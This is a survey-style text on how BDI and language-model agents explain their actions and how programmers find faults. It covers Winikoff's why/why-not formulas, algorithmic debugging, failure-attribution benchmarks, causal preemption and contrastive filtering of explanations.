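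The explanations given by MYCIN, a famous early medical expert system, were considered useful mainly to the developers who debugged it, according to *Self-Explaining Cognitive Agents*, a page on the wiki for GOAL, the agent language that Hindriks used. Conversely, *The "Why did you do that?" Button* (Koeman, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) adapts methods for debugging agents to answer questions from people who use robots.

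### When the debugger asks and the programmer judges

With why-questions, the programmer still has to choose which question to ask next. In algorithmic debugging, which Ehud Shapiro proposed in 1982 for logic programs, the debugger picks a piece of the computation and the programmer says whether its result was right. The programmer's answers supply a judgement about what the program should have done, which the Whyline lacked.

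Ahlbrecht's *An algorithmic debugging approach for BDI agents* applies the method to agents with explicit goals and plans. The debugger takes a trace of the run and arranges the goals in a tree, with each goal above the subgoals that its plan created. It then goes through the tree, shows the programmer what the agent believed when it finished a goal, and asks whether the agent had achieved it. If the programmer says yes, the debugger skips everything below that goal; otherwise it moves down to the subgoals. When it reaches a failed goal with no failed subgoals, the fault should be in the plan for that goal.

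In Ahlbrecht's example, an agent has to find a red block, package it and deliver it to another room. The delivery fails, although the agent program reports no error. The debugger first asks whether the whole task was done correctly, and the programmer answers no. The next two answers are yes, because the agent prepared itself correctly and picked up a red block. The fourth question is about packaging, and the programmer answers no because the block is packaged but the agent is no longer holding it. The packaging plan made the agent put the block down but didn't make it pick the block up again. The programmer had to judge four of the twelve goals in the tree.

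The shortcut assumes, as Ahlbrecht states, that if the agent achieved a goal, there is no bug in any of that goal's subgoals. But an agent can reach a goal by luck, or cause damage along the way, and the debugger would then skip the faulty part. The method also struggles to find a goal that the agent should have adopted but didn't, because that goal isn't in the tree. A why-not-question would be the natural way to look for it.

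The saving also depends on the shape of the tree. If each goal has only one subgoal, or a plan keeps calling itself until it succeeds, the programmer has to check the run almost step by step. The method also needs further work to handle goals that the agent pursues in parallel. Ahlbrecht suggests using algorithmic debugging to find the faulty plan, then why-questions to find the faulty line within it. He built a prototype but left a study with agent programmers for future work.

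### Finding faults in language-model agents

In a language-model agent, a large language model outputs each next action, usually a call to a tool such as a search engine or code editor. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out that such an agent can fail without raising any error, and that the effects of a bad decision may appear only many steps later. The records are also long. *AgentStepper* (Hutter and Pradel, 2026) cites averages of 23,000 to 1.2 million tokens (words or pieces of words) per run for different programming agents.

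Hutter and Pradel built a debugger for these agents. It displays a run as two parallel conversations, one with the model and one with the tools, summarizes each message in one sentence, and shows how the agent's files changed after each step. It does not answer why-questions. They tested it with 12 computer science students and doctoral candidates. Half used the debugger, and half read the raw logs.

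People understood a run about as well with the debugger as with logs, scoring 67 percent and 64 percent on questions about it. The debugger seemed to help much more with finding bugs. People found the bug in 6 of 10 attempts with the debugger and 2 of 12 with logs. In one case, a tool reported success although the agent's change never reached the code. This was easy to see from the file changes but hard to see from the log. A trace that records only what the tools report would not show this kind of fault.

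The samples are tiny, however. On each bug, one of six people succeeded with logs and three of five with the debugger. If the debugger made no difference, a gap that large in its favour would still turn up about one time in five, so the paper's claim of statistical significance for each bug looks too strong. Both bugs were also in the ordinary code around the model, so the study did not test whether people can find where the model itself made a bad decision.

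Manglik, Kalmath and colleagues (2026), in *Insights Generator*, studied a later stage, when engineers use a diagnosis to improve an agent. Their system looks for patterns across many traces and writes a report. Professional engineers had 90 minutes to improve a spreadsheet agent that started with a 27 percent success rate. Six engineers who received these reports raised it to 57.4 percent on average, while six who received reports from a simpler AI system reached 43.2 percent. On a harder set of professional tasks, with eight engineers per group, neither group changed the agent's score by much more than a point.

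The spreadsheet result is good evidence that the quality of a diagnosis matters, but it doesn't show how much a report helps compared with none, because every engineer received one. Experts rated individual findings from the two kinds of report almost equally, at 4.25 and 4.22 out of 5, and agreed little with one another. Readers' opinions of a diagnosis may therefore be a poor guide to whether it helps anyone fix the agent.

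Most current research tries to automate the search. In the usual test, called failure attribution, a program is given the trace of a failed run and must identify the step that caused the failure and, if several agents worked together, the agent responsible. In 2025 *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* introduced a benchmark, Who&When, with failures from 127 multi-agent systems. The best method identified the right agent 53.5 percent of the time but the right step only 14.2 percent.

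Newer models do much better. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, tested several on the same benchmark, which has short traces averaging 9 steps and long ones averaging 29. *FALAT* (2026) describes a method that guides a model's search by tracking which steps depend on which. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

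| System | Agent, short traces | Step, short traces | Agent, long traces | Step, long traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.1 | 52.4 | 67.9 | 35.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.9 | 46.0 | 78.6 | 39.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.7 | 50.8 | 82.1 | 35.7 |
| *FALAT*, best version | 68.0 | 46.0 | 73.0 | 29.1 |

Even the best of these systems names the wrong step about half the time on short traces and 60% of the time on long ones. A programmer could start from such an answer but would have to check it. Small differences in the table mean little. The percentages that Zheng and colleagues report for long traces are consistent with a test set of only 28 traces, in which one trace changes the score by 3.6 percentage points.

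Other recent results are in the same range or lower. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports a method that finds the right step 50 percent of the time across both kinds of trace by first filtering out irrelevant parts of the run. In *ReCast* (2026), three models that judged traces one step at a time found the right step 11 to 32 percent of the time on Who&When and a second benchmark.

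It is unclear to what extent better models will solve the problem. *FALAT* reports that larger models alone do not reliably find the step, and Zheng and colleagues see no clear trend with model size. But in their own figures, the large commercial models score 43 to 52 percent on short traces, against 8 to 22 percent for small open models, and are also well ahead on long traces.

Zheng and colleagues also found that small models contain more information about the fault than their answers show. They trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of one such model, Qwen 7B, as it processed each trace. The classifier picked the right step in 48 percent of short traces, compared with at most 14 percent for the model when asked directly. The comparison somewhat favours the classifier because it was trained on traces with the faulty step marked.

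*Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) notes that tracing long runs by hand is expensive and inconsistent, and that experts' labels for the decisive step are often ambiguous. *Who&When Pro* avoids the problem by replaying the start of a successful run and then inserting an error, so the correct label is known for all 12,326 of its failed traces. However, an inserted error may be easier or harder to spot than one an agent makes by itself.

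## How does an agent with explicit plans work out why it did, or did not do, something?

A BDI agent can answer many why-questions mechanically, because its program specifies the options at each choice point and the tests for choosing between them. In his 2017 paper on debugging, Winikoff formally defines answers to four kinds of question: why the agent took a step, why it did not, why it believed something, and why it did not.

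The definitions apply to a version of AgentSpeak, a language for BDI agents. An AgentSpeak program keeps its plans in a fixed order. The agent starts the first applicable plan and keeps the rest as backups in case that plan fails. Each step in a plan's body can be an action, a change to the agent's beliefs, a test of a condition, or a further goal.

All four definitions share one principle: an earlier choice point explains a step if a different choice there would not have led to that step. The principle considers every run that the program allows, including runs in which the agent picked another plan or an action failed. If the cleaning robot mopped the bathroom but could have gone to the hall, the point at which it chose the bathroom explains the mopping.

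A step usually has many explanations of this kind, some of them from much earlier in the run. Winikoff's method gives the nearest one, and the programmer can then ask "why?" about that answer. The programmer can repeat this until they reach the goal they gave the agent, for which the only reply is "because that was the initial goal that you specified".

The principle also sets a standard for judging methods. Winikoff calls a method for answering a type of question complete if it can give every possible explanation, meaning every earlier choice point where a different choice would have affected the answer. He leaves a proof of completeness to future work, and his definition for beliefs is deliberately incomplete.

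### "Why did you do that?"

Suppose the cleaning robot has three plans for its morning goal, in the order kitchen, bathroom, hall, and its bathroom plan is to drive there and then mop. In a simplified notation, Winikoff's answer to "why did you do step S at point N?" is:

why(S, N) = adopted(t, N₀) ∧ selected(π, N₀) ∧ succeeded(S₁) ∧ … ∧ succeeded(Sₖ)

The symbol ∧ means "and". The agent took the step because it adopted the goal t at an earlier point N₀, because it selected π, the plan that contains S, and because all the steps before S in that plan succeeded. The part about selection expands further, with G standing for the plan's context condition:

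selected(π, N₀) = true(G, N₀) ∧ [for each plan πᵢ before π: false(Gᵢ, N₀) or failed(πᵢ)]

The context condition of π held, and every plan ahead of it in the order either was inapplicable or had already failed.

If asked why it mopped the bathroom, the robot would answer that it had the goal of cleaning a room, believed the bathroom was empty, did not believe the kitchen was empty, and managed to drive to the bathroom. The answer omits the hall because the plan for the hall comes after the one for the bathroom and had no effect on the choice. If the kitchen were empty but its door were shut, the robot would explain that it tried the kitchen first and failed because of the door.

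"Succeeded" and "failed" are also shorthand for reasons. An action succeeds because its precondition (what must be true for the action to work) held. A test succeeds because its condition held. A further goal succeeds because one of the plans for it worked, so the answer must also cover why the agent selected that plan. A goal fails because no plan was applicable or every applicable plan failed. A change to the agent's beliefs can't fail, so its success needs no reason.

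The formulas refer to what the agent believed at N₀, when it adopted the goal. In Winikoff's version of AgentSpeak, the agent tests all the context conditions at that moment and does not test them again. If someone walks into the bathroom while the robot is still trying to open the kitchen door, the robot will still try its bathroom plan next, and the correct explanation is that the bathroom was empty at nine o'clock. Some other agent platforms test the conditions later, so an explainer for those would have to look up the agent's beliefs at that later time.

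Hindriks had sketched a simpler answer that cites the rule's condition and the action's precondition. This was enough for GOAL, whose rules mostly pair a condition with a response, but it does not cover a plan with several steps, or a backup plan that runs only because another plan failed.

### "Why did you believe that?"

To explain why the agent believed a condition C at point N, Winikoff looks for the moment when C became true. If C was true from the start of the run, the answer is just that. If the agent did not believe C at N, the answer is that the question is mistaken. In the usual case, some step S made C true at an earlier point N₁, and C stayed true until N:

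why(C, N) = done(S, N₁) ∧ true(C₀, N₁)

C₀ is the part of C that was already true. Suppose the robot believed at half past nine that the bathroom was clean and empty. It had mopped at twenty past nine, which made the room clean but did not make it empty. A full answer is therefore that it mopped and that the bathroom was already empty. Hindriks's version left out C₀, so a programmer using it could miss the fault. If the bathroom was in fact occupied, the mistake is in the belief that it was empty, and asking about the mopping would not uncover it.

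Winikoff departs from completeness here. Between twenty past and half past nine, the robot took other steps, and the belief might not have survived if one of them had gone differently, for example if the robot had chosen a route that carried mud back into the bathroom. By the principle, each of those steps belongs in the explanation. Winikoff leaves them out because a programmer who asks why the agent believes C wants to know where C became true, and a list of everything that didn't disturb it would make that hard to find.

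### "Why didn't you do that?"

Winikoff assumes that a programmer who asks why the agent did not take an expected step is looking at the step it took instead. The method finds the goal that led to the step taken, then looks for a plan for the same goal that contains the expected step. The answer depends on what happened to that plan.

| What happened to the plan with the expected step | Example from the cleaning robot |
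|---|---|
| It was not applicable | "I didn't mop the kitchen because I didn't believe it was empty." |
| The agent started it, but it failed before the step | "I started on the kitchen but couldn't get through the door." |
| The agent never reached it, because an earlier plan succeeded | "I didn't mop the hall because my plan for the bathroom worked." |

The agent may also have taken the step, in which case the system answers "I did". If the step came later than the programmer expected, the system adds that it happened later in the run.

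When several plans contain the expected step, the method explains each of them and joins the explanations with "or". When none does, it reports that the goal could not have led directly to that step. The report includes "directly" because Winikoff considers only plans that contain the step themselves. If the robot's kitchen plan adopts a further goal of cleaning the floor, and only the plan for that goal includes mopping, the search will not find it. The programmer would have to ask about the floor-cleaning goal.

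The answer about the hall also doesn't explain why the bathroom plan came before the hall plan. It explains only why the bathroom plan succeeded, by citing the conditions that let each of its steps work. The order is the most useful fact for an owner who wants a clean hall, but the owner, unlike a programmer, can't see it in the source code.

### "Why didn't you believe that?"

An AgentSpeak agent treats anything it can't derive from its beliefs as false. Hindriks concluded that "why didn't you believe C?" means the same as "why did you believe not-C?" Treating the two questions as the same works well when something made C false. If a robot no longer believes the bathroom is clean, the answer might be that it noted a muddy footprint at ten o'clock.

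It works badly when C was never true. Suppose the programmer expected the robot to know that the bin was full, but it didn't. If the programmer asks why the robot believed that the bin was not full, it can only reply that it had believed this since the start of the run. The fault may be that the robot never ran the step that checks the bin, but the reply doesn't show this.

Winikoff therefore adds a search through the program for any step that would have helped make C true. For each one, the answer explains why the agent didn't take it earlier. The robot could now reply that it did not check the bin because the plan containing the check was not applicable. Like the Whyline, the method has to examine code that never ran.

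Winikoff stresses that these extra explanations are speculative, because many plans might contain a suitable step and the agent might have taken it at many different moments. He suggests offering them only on request, or when C has never been true. The search also needs information that is in neither the trace nor the agent's program. For example, the program includes the action "check the bin" but not what the robot learns from it, so Winikoff supplies a separate description of each action's preconditions and effects. If that description is wrong or incomplete, the search will miss the relevant step.

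Every why-not-question starts from an expectation, and sometimes that expectation is wrong. The programmer may wrongly believe that the kitchen was empty, or may have forgotten a plan. For such cases, *Explaining BDI agent behaviour through dialogue* (Dennis and Oren, 2022) proposes a conversation between two parties who may hold different views of the beliefs, plans and outside events behind the agent's behaviour. Each party has its own trace and reveals it to the other piece by piece.

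### Finding a fault in a block-delivery program

Winikoff demonstrates his method on an agent that must deliver coloured blocks to a drop zone in a set order. Its goal is "deliver", and all but the first of its five plans end by adopting that goal again.

| Order | Context condition | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No more blocks are needed | Stop |
| 2 | It knows of a block of the next colour and isn't holding that block | Go to the block and pick it up |
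| 3 | It is holding a block of the next colour | Go to the drop zone and put the block down |
| 4 | It is holding a block of another colour | Put the block down |
| 5 | It knows of a place it has not visited | Go there |

Room 1 contains a red block, rooms 2 and 3 contain a blue block each, and room 4 contains a yellow block. The agent must deliver red, then yellow, then blue. It delivers the red and yellow blocks, and at step 14 it picks up the blue block in room 3, the last block it needs. It then goes to room 2 and, at step 17, tries to pick up the other blue block. The action fails because the agent can hold only one block. The agent falls back on plan 3, takes the block it already has to the drop zone, and finishes the task.

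The programmer starts from the failed action and asks, "Why did you do pickUp at 17?" The agent answers that it adopted the goal "deliver" at step 15 and that the condition of plan 2 was true. The block in room 2 was blue, blue was the next colour, and the agent was not holding that block. Plan 1 did not apply because there was still a block to deliver. The step before the pick-up, going to the block, succeeded because nobody had delivered that block yet. The programmer sees that the agent should not have used plan 2, because it already had a blue block.

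The programmer would naturally ask next why the agent didn't go to the drop zone instead. The agent did go there, at step 18, so the programmer infers that the right plan was available and that the fault must be in the condition of plan 2 or in the order of the plans.

In the third question, the programmer asks why the agent believed the condition of plan 2 at step 15. The agent replies that it put down the yellow block at step 12, when it already believed that the block in room 2 was blue and that it wasn't holding that block. Putting down the yellow block made blue the next colour, and the other two beliefs make up the leftover condition C₀.

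Two of these three beliefs look reasonable, so the programmer asks why the agent believed at step 12 that it was not holding the block in room 2. That had been true since the start of the run. This is odd because the condition should change whenever the agent picks something up, and it leads the programmer to the mistake. Plan 2 checks whether the agent is holding the particular block it is about to fetch, when it should check whether the agent is holding any block.

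The programmer reached the faulty condition by asking questions, but the answers did not identify it as faulty. The first answer already showed the condition, so an experienced programmer might have noticed the problem there. Winikoff defends the method by arguing that cause and effect can be far apart even in a program this simple.

The reply "I did" also left out the useful fact that the drop-zone plan was applicable at step 15, and the agent passed it over because plan 2 came first. None of Winikoff's three why-not cases describes this situation, since the drop-zone plan was applicable and had not failed, and plan 2 did not succeed. The agent had not reached the drop-zone plan yet. A reply that named plan 2 as the obstacle would have made the third question easier to find.

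The example never uses the question "why didn't you believe?", so it doesn't show whether the speculative search produces a manageable number of answers. Winikoff says his prototype does not properly handle a plan that applies in two ways at once, as plan 2 does when the agent knows of two blue blocks and holds neither. He adds that it cannot explain plans triggered by a new belief, or agents that pursue several goals at once.

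### Several tasks at once, and people who don't program

Koeman and colleagues studied agents with several goals, using Gwendolen, a BDI language in which an agent can have many intentions under way. By default, the agent takes the intention at the front of a queue, carries out one step of it, and moves it to the back. Winikoff had assumed that the agent finishes each plan before doing anything else.

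When an agent interleaves plans, it is easy to connect a step to the wrong plan. Suppose the cleaning robot is partway through its bathroom plan when its battery runs low and it selects a recharging plan. Both plans include driving. If the robot then drives as the next step of the bathroom plan and the owner asks why, a program that searches for the most recent plan that includes driving would wrongly give the low battery as the reason.

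Koeman and colleagues therefore give each intention a number that stays the same as the intention changes. To explain an action, their program goes back through the trace to the last point where the agent selected a plan containing that action for the same intention. It reports the selected plan, the condition the agent believed at the time, and the event the plan was responding to. A belief can come from the programmer at the start, from perception, or from a plan that added it. An explanation that reaches a perception stops there. If a robot mistook a coat for a person, the explanation would report only that the robot perceived someone, and an engineer would need other data to find out why.

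Koeman and colleagues also adapted the answers for people who use a robot but don't program it. By default, an explanation ends at the reason the agent selected a plan or created an intention, and the user has to ask for anything earlier. The explanation leaves out the success of the plan's previous steps, because they doubt that users would regard this as part of the reason. For each application, the developers write a dictionary that translates the program's terms into English, so that "state(X)" becomes "the robot is in state X".

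Koeman and colleagues tried the system on a program that guides an unmanned aircraft between the legs of an oil rig, choosing a route according to the wind and its tolerance for risk. The program's developers said the explanations would be useful to the expert operators, but no operators took part. The system answers only why-questions. Koeman and colleagues left why-not-questions for later, and expect that they may have to restore the information about previous steps to answer them, since an earlier failure may explain why an action is missing.

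Numbering the intentions does not explain how the agent divides its time between them. The trace records which intention the agent worked on at each moment, but none of the published rules for answering questions uses that record. By Winikoff's principle, selecting which intention to work on is also a choice point. If the robot had continued with the bathroom instead of turning to its battery, it might have run out of power before reaching its dock.

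Intentions can also interfere with each other. Ahlbrecht describes an agent that achieves a subgoal it will need later, but another of its intentions undoes the result, and the original plan fails. Winikoff's definition for beliefs already allows the responsible step to come from a different intention, so a programmer could use a why-question to trace the failure to that step. The programmer would still have to decide whether the failed plan should have coped with the change or the other intention should not have caused it.

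*AgentSpeaX* (Winikoff, Daoui and colleagues, 2026) presents a later system for AgentSpeak. It attaches a time to every belief and goal in an answer, which matters when an agent uses the same plan repeatedly. In the paper's example, a cleaning robot explains why it picked up a piece of garbage, and its reasons include both that there was garbage and that there was none. The times remove the contradiction by showing that there was no garbage at time 1, so the robot moved on, and that it found some at time 2.

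The system also has a procedure that removes from an action's precondition any conditions that earlier steps ensured. For example, if a robot had just driven to the bathroom, its explanation for mopping there need not mention that it was in the bathroom. The 2017 paper described the similar leftover condition C₀ only informally.

However, the published rules leave out part of the older method. They cite earlier plans whose conditions did not hold, but not earlier plans that failed when the agent tried them. For the demonstration, Winikoff and colleagues also converted the record of the run by hand into the form the explainer needs. Even the short excerpt they print from the answer about the garbage lists eight factors, more than most people would want to hear.

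### When a backup plan would have done the same thing

Winikoff's principle and his formulas do not always agree. Suppose the cleaning robot has two plans for the goal of ending its shift. The recharging plan applies when the battery is low, and its steps are to drive to the dock and charge. The shutdown plan applies when the floors are clean, and its steps are to drive to the dock and switch off. One morning both plans apply. The robot uses the recharging plan, which comes first, and its owner asks why it drove to the dock.

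According to the formula, the robot drove to the dock because it had the goal of ending its shift and its battery was low. According to the principle, only the goal explains the drive. The choice of plan explains nothing, because the shutdown plan would also have sent the robot to the dock. The formula seems to give the better answer, since the low battery led the robot to drive there.

Philosophers call this problem preemption. Under the simplest test of causation, one event causes another if the second would not have happened without the first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) describes a standard case in which this test fails. Two assassins aim at a dictator. One shoots and kills him, and the other sees this and doesn't fire. The shooter caused the death, even though the other assassin would have killed him if she hadn't.

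David Lewis, whose theory started from the but-for test, dealt with such cases by looking for a chain of events in which each depends on the one before. Once the bullet is in the air, the second assassin has given up, so the death depends on the bullet, and the bullet depends on the shooter. This solution does not work for the robot, because an AgentSpeak agent keeps its backup plans until the current plan has succeeded. If the recharging plan had failed at any point before the drive, the shutdown plan would have taken over, so the trip to the dock does not depend on the recharging plan at any of those points.

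The robot's case is closer to an example in *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Beckers, 2025). Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it, and Billy's would have hit it a moment later. Beckers calls Billy's throw a backup process and proposes that Suzy's throw is a cause because the shattering would depend on her throw if one ignored the backup.

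One way to make "ignoring the backup" precise is to use the definition of actual cause that *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015) introduced and *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) restates. It repeats the but-for test while holding chosen other facts as they actually were. In the robot's case, we hold fixed that the shutdown plan did not run. The robot would then not have gone to the dock if its battery had been full, so the low battery counts as a cause.

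Questions about beliefs raise the same problem. If the robot mops the bathroom at nine and again at ten, the owner might ask at eleven why it believes the bathroom is clean. Winikoff's formula gives the mopping at nine as the reason, because that is when the belief became true. But without that mopping, the one at ten would have produced the same belief. *On the Semantics of Primary Cause in Hybrid Dynamic Domains* (2026) repairs the but-for test by replacing both the cause and any preempted actions with steps that do nothing. Without either mopping, the robot would not have believed the bathroom was clean.

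Other researchers avoid the but-for test from the start. *Towards A Logical Account of Epistemic Causality* (2019) reviews a definition by which one finds the action that made a condition true, works out what had to hold just before that action, and then looks for the cause of that. This is very close to Winikoff's procedure for beliefs, including the leftover condition and the repeated question. *Behaviour Explanation via Causal Analysis of Mental States* (2022) extends this work to an agent's goals and intentions to explain its behaviour.

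This suggests why Winikoff's formulas do better than his principle, since they use the trace to describe how the agent arrived at the step and do not depend on what would have happened otherwise. It also weakens his standard of completeness. A method could meet that standard without mentioning the low battery, because choosing the recharging plan made no difference to whether the robot drove to the dock.

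Defining the step more narrowly might save the principle, but it would then allow far too many explanations. Winikoff identifies each step by its position in the run, so the drive to the dock under the shutdown plan might count as a different step. If the exact position matters, though, any earlier choice that delayed the robot by a moment would also count as an explanation of the drive.

The block-delivery run also contains a backup case. The agent went to the drop zone at step 18 only after it had tried and failed to pick up a second block. With the corrected condition, it would have gone there anyway, slightly sooner, so under the but-for test the failed pick-up does not explain the trip. Winikoff's formula includes the failed pick-up because the agent tried plan 2 before plan 3, and this failed attempt is the most valuable part of the answer for a programmer.

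More refined definitions of cause have difficulties too. *Graded Causation and Defaults* (2013) compares the case of the backup assassin with one in which a bodyguard puts an antidote in someone's coffee, and a second person adds poison only because the antidote is there. The victim survives. The two cases have the same causal structure, so a definition based on structure alone that counts the shooter as a cause of the death must also count the antidote as a cause of the survival. Most people accept the first verdict and reject the second. The paper separates the cases by ranking some situations as more normal than others. Neither a trace nor a plan library contains such a ranking, so a designer who wanted explanations to match people's judgements in these cases would have to supply one.

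The best answer also depends on what the asker intends to do with it. A programmer looking for a fault needs to know which plan ran. An owner may only want to stop the robot from driving to the dock mid-morning. If told only that the battery was low, the owner might charge it fully overnight and find that the robot still makes the trip. The robot should add that it would probably have gone anyway because the floors were clean. An explainer could easily find the backup shutdown plan, since Winikoff's trace lists the plans that were applicable when the agent adopted the goal, but the trace doesn't show whether that plan would have succeeded, because it never ran.

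## How is a complete answer cut down to what the asker wants to know?

A complete answer lists every condition that helped produce an action, and most of those conditions don't interest the person asking. In one of Winikoff's examples, a rescue drone hands supplies to a first responder and gives seven reasons for doing so, including that its battery is not low and that it has received no new requests. The drone might have acted differently if either had been false. But someone who wonders why it didn't fly to the depot needs only three of the seven reasons: it was holding the supplies, it had reached the responder, and it had not yet delivered them.

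Winikoff's 2017 method keeps answers short by reporting the nearest choice point and letting the programmer ask for more. His 2026 method collects reasons from the whole run and uses the foil to decide which ones to keep.

### The coffee example

The newer method works on a goal-plan tree, a diagram of an agent's goals, the plans that achieve them, and the steps in each plan. The standard example, which Winikoff and colleagues introduced, is an agent that wants coffee at a university:

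- **Get coffee** (choose one)
  - **Kitchen coffee**, if a staff card is available (in order)
    - Get a staff card (choose one): its own, if it has one, or a colleague's, if a colleague is available
    - Go to the kitchen
    - Get the coffee
  - **Office coffee**, if Ann is in her office (in order)
    - Go to Ann's office, get a coffee pod, get the coffee
  - **Shop coffee**, if the agent has money (in order)
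    - Go to the shop, pay, get the coffee

Suppose the agent gets its own card, goes to the kitchen and gets coffee there. It could have used a colleague's card, and it had money for the shop, but Ann was out. The full answer to "Why did you get your own card?" has six explanatory factors.

| Explanatory factor | Why it is in the full answer | Kept for "instead of a colleague's card"? |
|---|---|---|
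| Desire: it wanted kitchen coffee | Getting the card was part of this goal | No |
| Belief: it had its own card | The action required this | Yes |
| Belief: a staff card was available | The kitchen plan required this | No |
| Belief: Ann was not in her office | This ruled out office coffee | No |
| Valuing: it preferred its own card to a colleague's | Both cards were available | Yes |
| Valuing: it preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee | Both were available | No |

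This list already omits the desire for coffee, because wanting kitchen coffee implies it. Like AgentSpeaX, the method also leaves out any condition that an earlier step in the plan brought about.

The reasons for a choice also depend on how the agent chooses. In the coffee tree, the agent chooses freely, so the answer covers both the options it had to rule out and those it preferred less. If an agent tries its options in a fixed order, as in the 2017 method, the answer ignores the options after the chosen one. If the options exclude one another, the answer needs only the chosen option's condition, which implies that the others were unavailable.

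### Using the foil as a filter

Now suppose the person asks, "Why did you get your own card instead of a colleague's?" Winikoff treats the foil as a filter on the full answer. The method finds the closest choice point that the fact and the foil share, which here is the choice of a staff card. It then goes through the factors by type:

1. **Desires.** It drops any goal that both actions would have served. The agent would have wanted kitchen coffee with either card.
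2. **Conditions for the action.** It keeps what the action itself required, so the agent still mentions having its own card. It drops what earlier actions required.
3. **Conditions for plans.** It drops the conditions of any plan that contains both actions. The kitchen plan needed a staff card whichever one the agent used.
4. **Options ruled out.** It ignores choices above the closest shared one. Ann's absence mattered when the agent decided where to get coffee, not when it decided which card to use.
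5. **Valuings.** It treats these in the same way, so the preference for kitchen coffee over shop coffee goes and the preference between the cards stays.

The agent is left with two factors, that it had its own card and that it preferred to use it.

Step 2 assumes that someone who asks about the card had no objection to anything the agent did before that, so the method treats the card as the first surprise. Winikoff bases this assumption on the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims of conversation, by which people say what is relevant and no more than the listener needs. The assumption is less reliable if the asker didn't see the earlier actions. An owner who comes home to a finished job may ask about the last step because its result is still visible.

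The filter selects factors by their position in the tree, without directly comparing the two alternatives. If the person asks, "Why did you get your own card instead of going to the shop?", the closest shared choice is where to get coffee, at the top of the tree, so Winikoff's definitions keep all six factors. The agent would mention that Ann was out and that it preferred its own card to a colleague's, although neither explains why it didn't go to the shop. A stricter filter could keep only the four factors that concern the kitchen or the shop.

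Under Lipton's account of contrastive explanation, even the two-factor answer includes too much. The agent's own card and a colleague's card were both available, so only the preference made a difference, not availability.

A bare preference may not satisfy the asker either. Winikoff and colleagues' earlier system labels each source of coffee with its quality, cost and distance, and can use these labels to explain why the agent prefers one source. For example, the agent can say it chose the kitchen despite the poorer coffee because the kitchen was cheaper and closer than the shop. Winikoff says such labels would be straightforward to add to the newer method. They would make the answer a little longer, but probably more useful than dropping another factor would. In *Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour*, Winikoff and Sidorenko (2023) found evidence that explanations with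 a single factor are too short.

### When the asker doesn't name a foil

If the question has no stated foil, Winikoff's method works out the answer for every valid foil and combines the answers, so it drops a factor only if that factor is irrelevant to every foil.

A valid foil is an action the agent did not take but could have taken in place of the fact. Checking this properly would require searching through possible runs. Winikoff uses a simpler test on the tree, which requires that the two actions lie on different branches of a choice and that each be a possible first action on its branch. By this test, getting the agent's own card has three valid foils: getting a colleague's card, going to Ann's office, and going to the shop.

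The combined answer for these three foils contains all six factors because the shop foil alone brings them all back. Leaving out the foil therefore doesn't shorten the answer to this question.

The test also causes a problem for later steps. Going to the kitchen is never the first action of a plan, so it has no valid foils. If someone sees the agent heading for the kitchen and just asks why, the combined answer is empty. If they ask why it went there instead of the shop, the filter alone gives a reasonable answer, even though the shop isn't a valid foil. The agent made that choice one step earlier, when it got the card. A practical system could fall back on the full answer, or move the question to the first step of the plan.

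### How much shorter the answers become

Winikoff tested the filter on 1,000 randomly generated trees. Each had at least 20 nodes (goals or actions) and at most five levels, with two to five branches under each goal. He based these settings on a published tree with 22 nodes. For each action in a tree, a program generated a run that included the action, then compared the length of the full answer with the length of the contrastive answer for each valid foil.

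The filter removed more from longer full answers. Once the full answer had more than about ten factors, the median contrastive answer stayed roughly the same length. Winikoff also found that the filter substantially shortened answers for two trees from a programming competition, one for controlling an elevator and the other for logistics.

This is good evidence that contrastive answers can stay short in larger programs, where a full answer would be hardest to use. A full answer collects factors from every level of the tree, while a contrastive one goes no higher than the closest shared choice. But the test covered only questions with a stated foil, so it doesn't show how long the combined answers are when the foil is missing. It also weighted all valid foils equally, though people may be more likely to ask about distant alternatives, such as the shop, where the filter shortens the answer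 less. And it measured only length, not whether the remaining factors were the ones an asker would want.

### Different accounts for different people

A foil fits the answer to the question, but two people who ask the same question may still need different answers. *A multi-level explainability framework for engineering and understanding BDI agents* (Yan, Burattini et al., 2025) proposes separate accounts for developers, designers and end users. In its example, a household robot brings its owner beer but must respect a daily limit, and one day it refuses.

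| Level | Audience | Account of the refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Domain | End users and experts in the application | The robot checked the request and could not meet it because of the daily limit. |
| Design | Software designers | The goal of getting the owner a beer failed, and the robot handled the failure with its plan for "too much beer". |
| Implementation | Developers | The robot began a reasoning cycle, received a message, created a goal, selected a plan, put together the text of a refusal and sent it. |

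The accounts all start from the same log, which the system turns into a narrative, a series of sentences about what happened. It builds each higher-level event from one or more events on the level below. To explain an event, it picks out the earlier events on the same level that caused it. A user should never have to look at another level to understand the answer.

However, a higher-level explanation can hide a fault. In Yan and colleagues' program, the robot refuses only if the owner has already had more than ten beers, so it would serve an eleventh before announcing that the limit is ten. The explanation given to the end user would be the same with or without this mistake, and a developer would have to read the code to find it.

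The prototype produces only the two technical accounts. To produce the end user's account, someone has to describe the system's purpose in the user's own terms, for example by listing the steps of a successful beer delivery and the ways a delivery can fail. Yan and colleagues left this for future work.

### Finding the disagreement through dialogue

A conversation lets people skip what they already know. Dennis and Oren's dialogue is meant to find where the agent's trace of what it did differs from the person's trace of what they think the agent should have done.

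In the first example, a planetary rover has reached a waypoint and should drive on to take a sample, but it stays put. A person asks why it didn't move. The rover asks why it should have, and the person names the plan they expected it to use. This plan required the rover to be at the waypoint, to have the goal of reaching the sampling site, and to believe the terrain was safe. The rover agrees that the first two conditions held, but says it had stopped believing the terrain was safe two steps earlier. When the person asks why, it replies that it perceived the change.

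The conversation stops there because a perception comes from outside the program. It can also stop when one side mentions a plan the other doesn't know, or when the two disagree about which plan has priority. In another example, a robot inspects barrels at a storage site when the person expected it to inspect a wall. Both inspections were due, and the dialogue shows that the person had the priorities reversed. Winikoff's 2017 answers treat the priority order as given.

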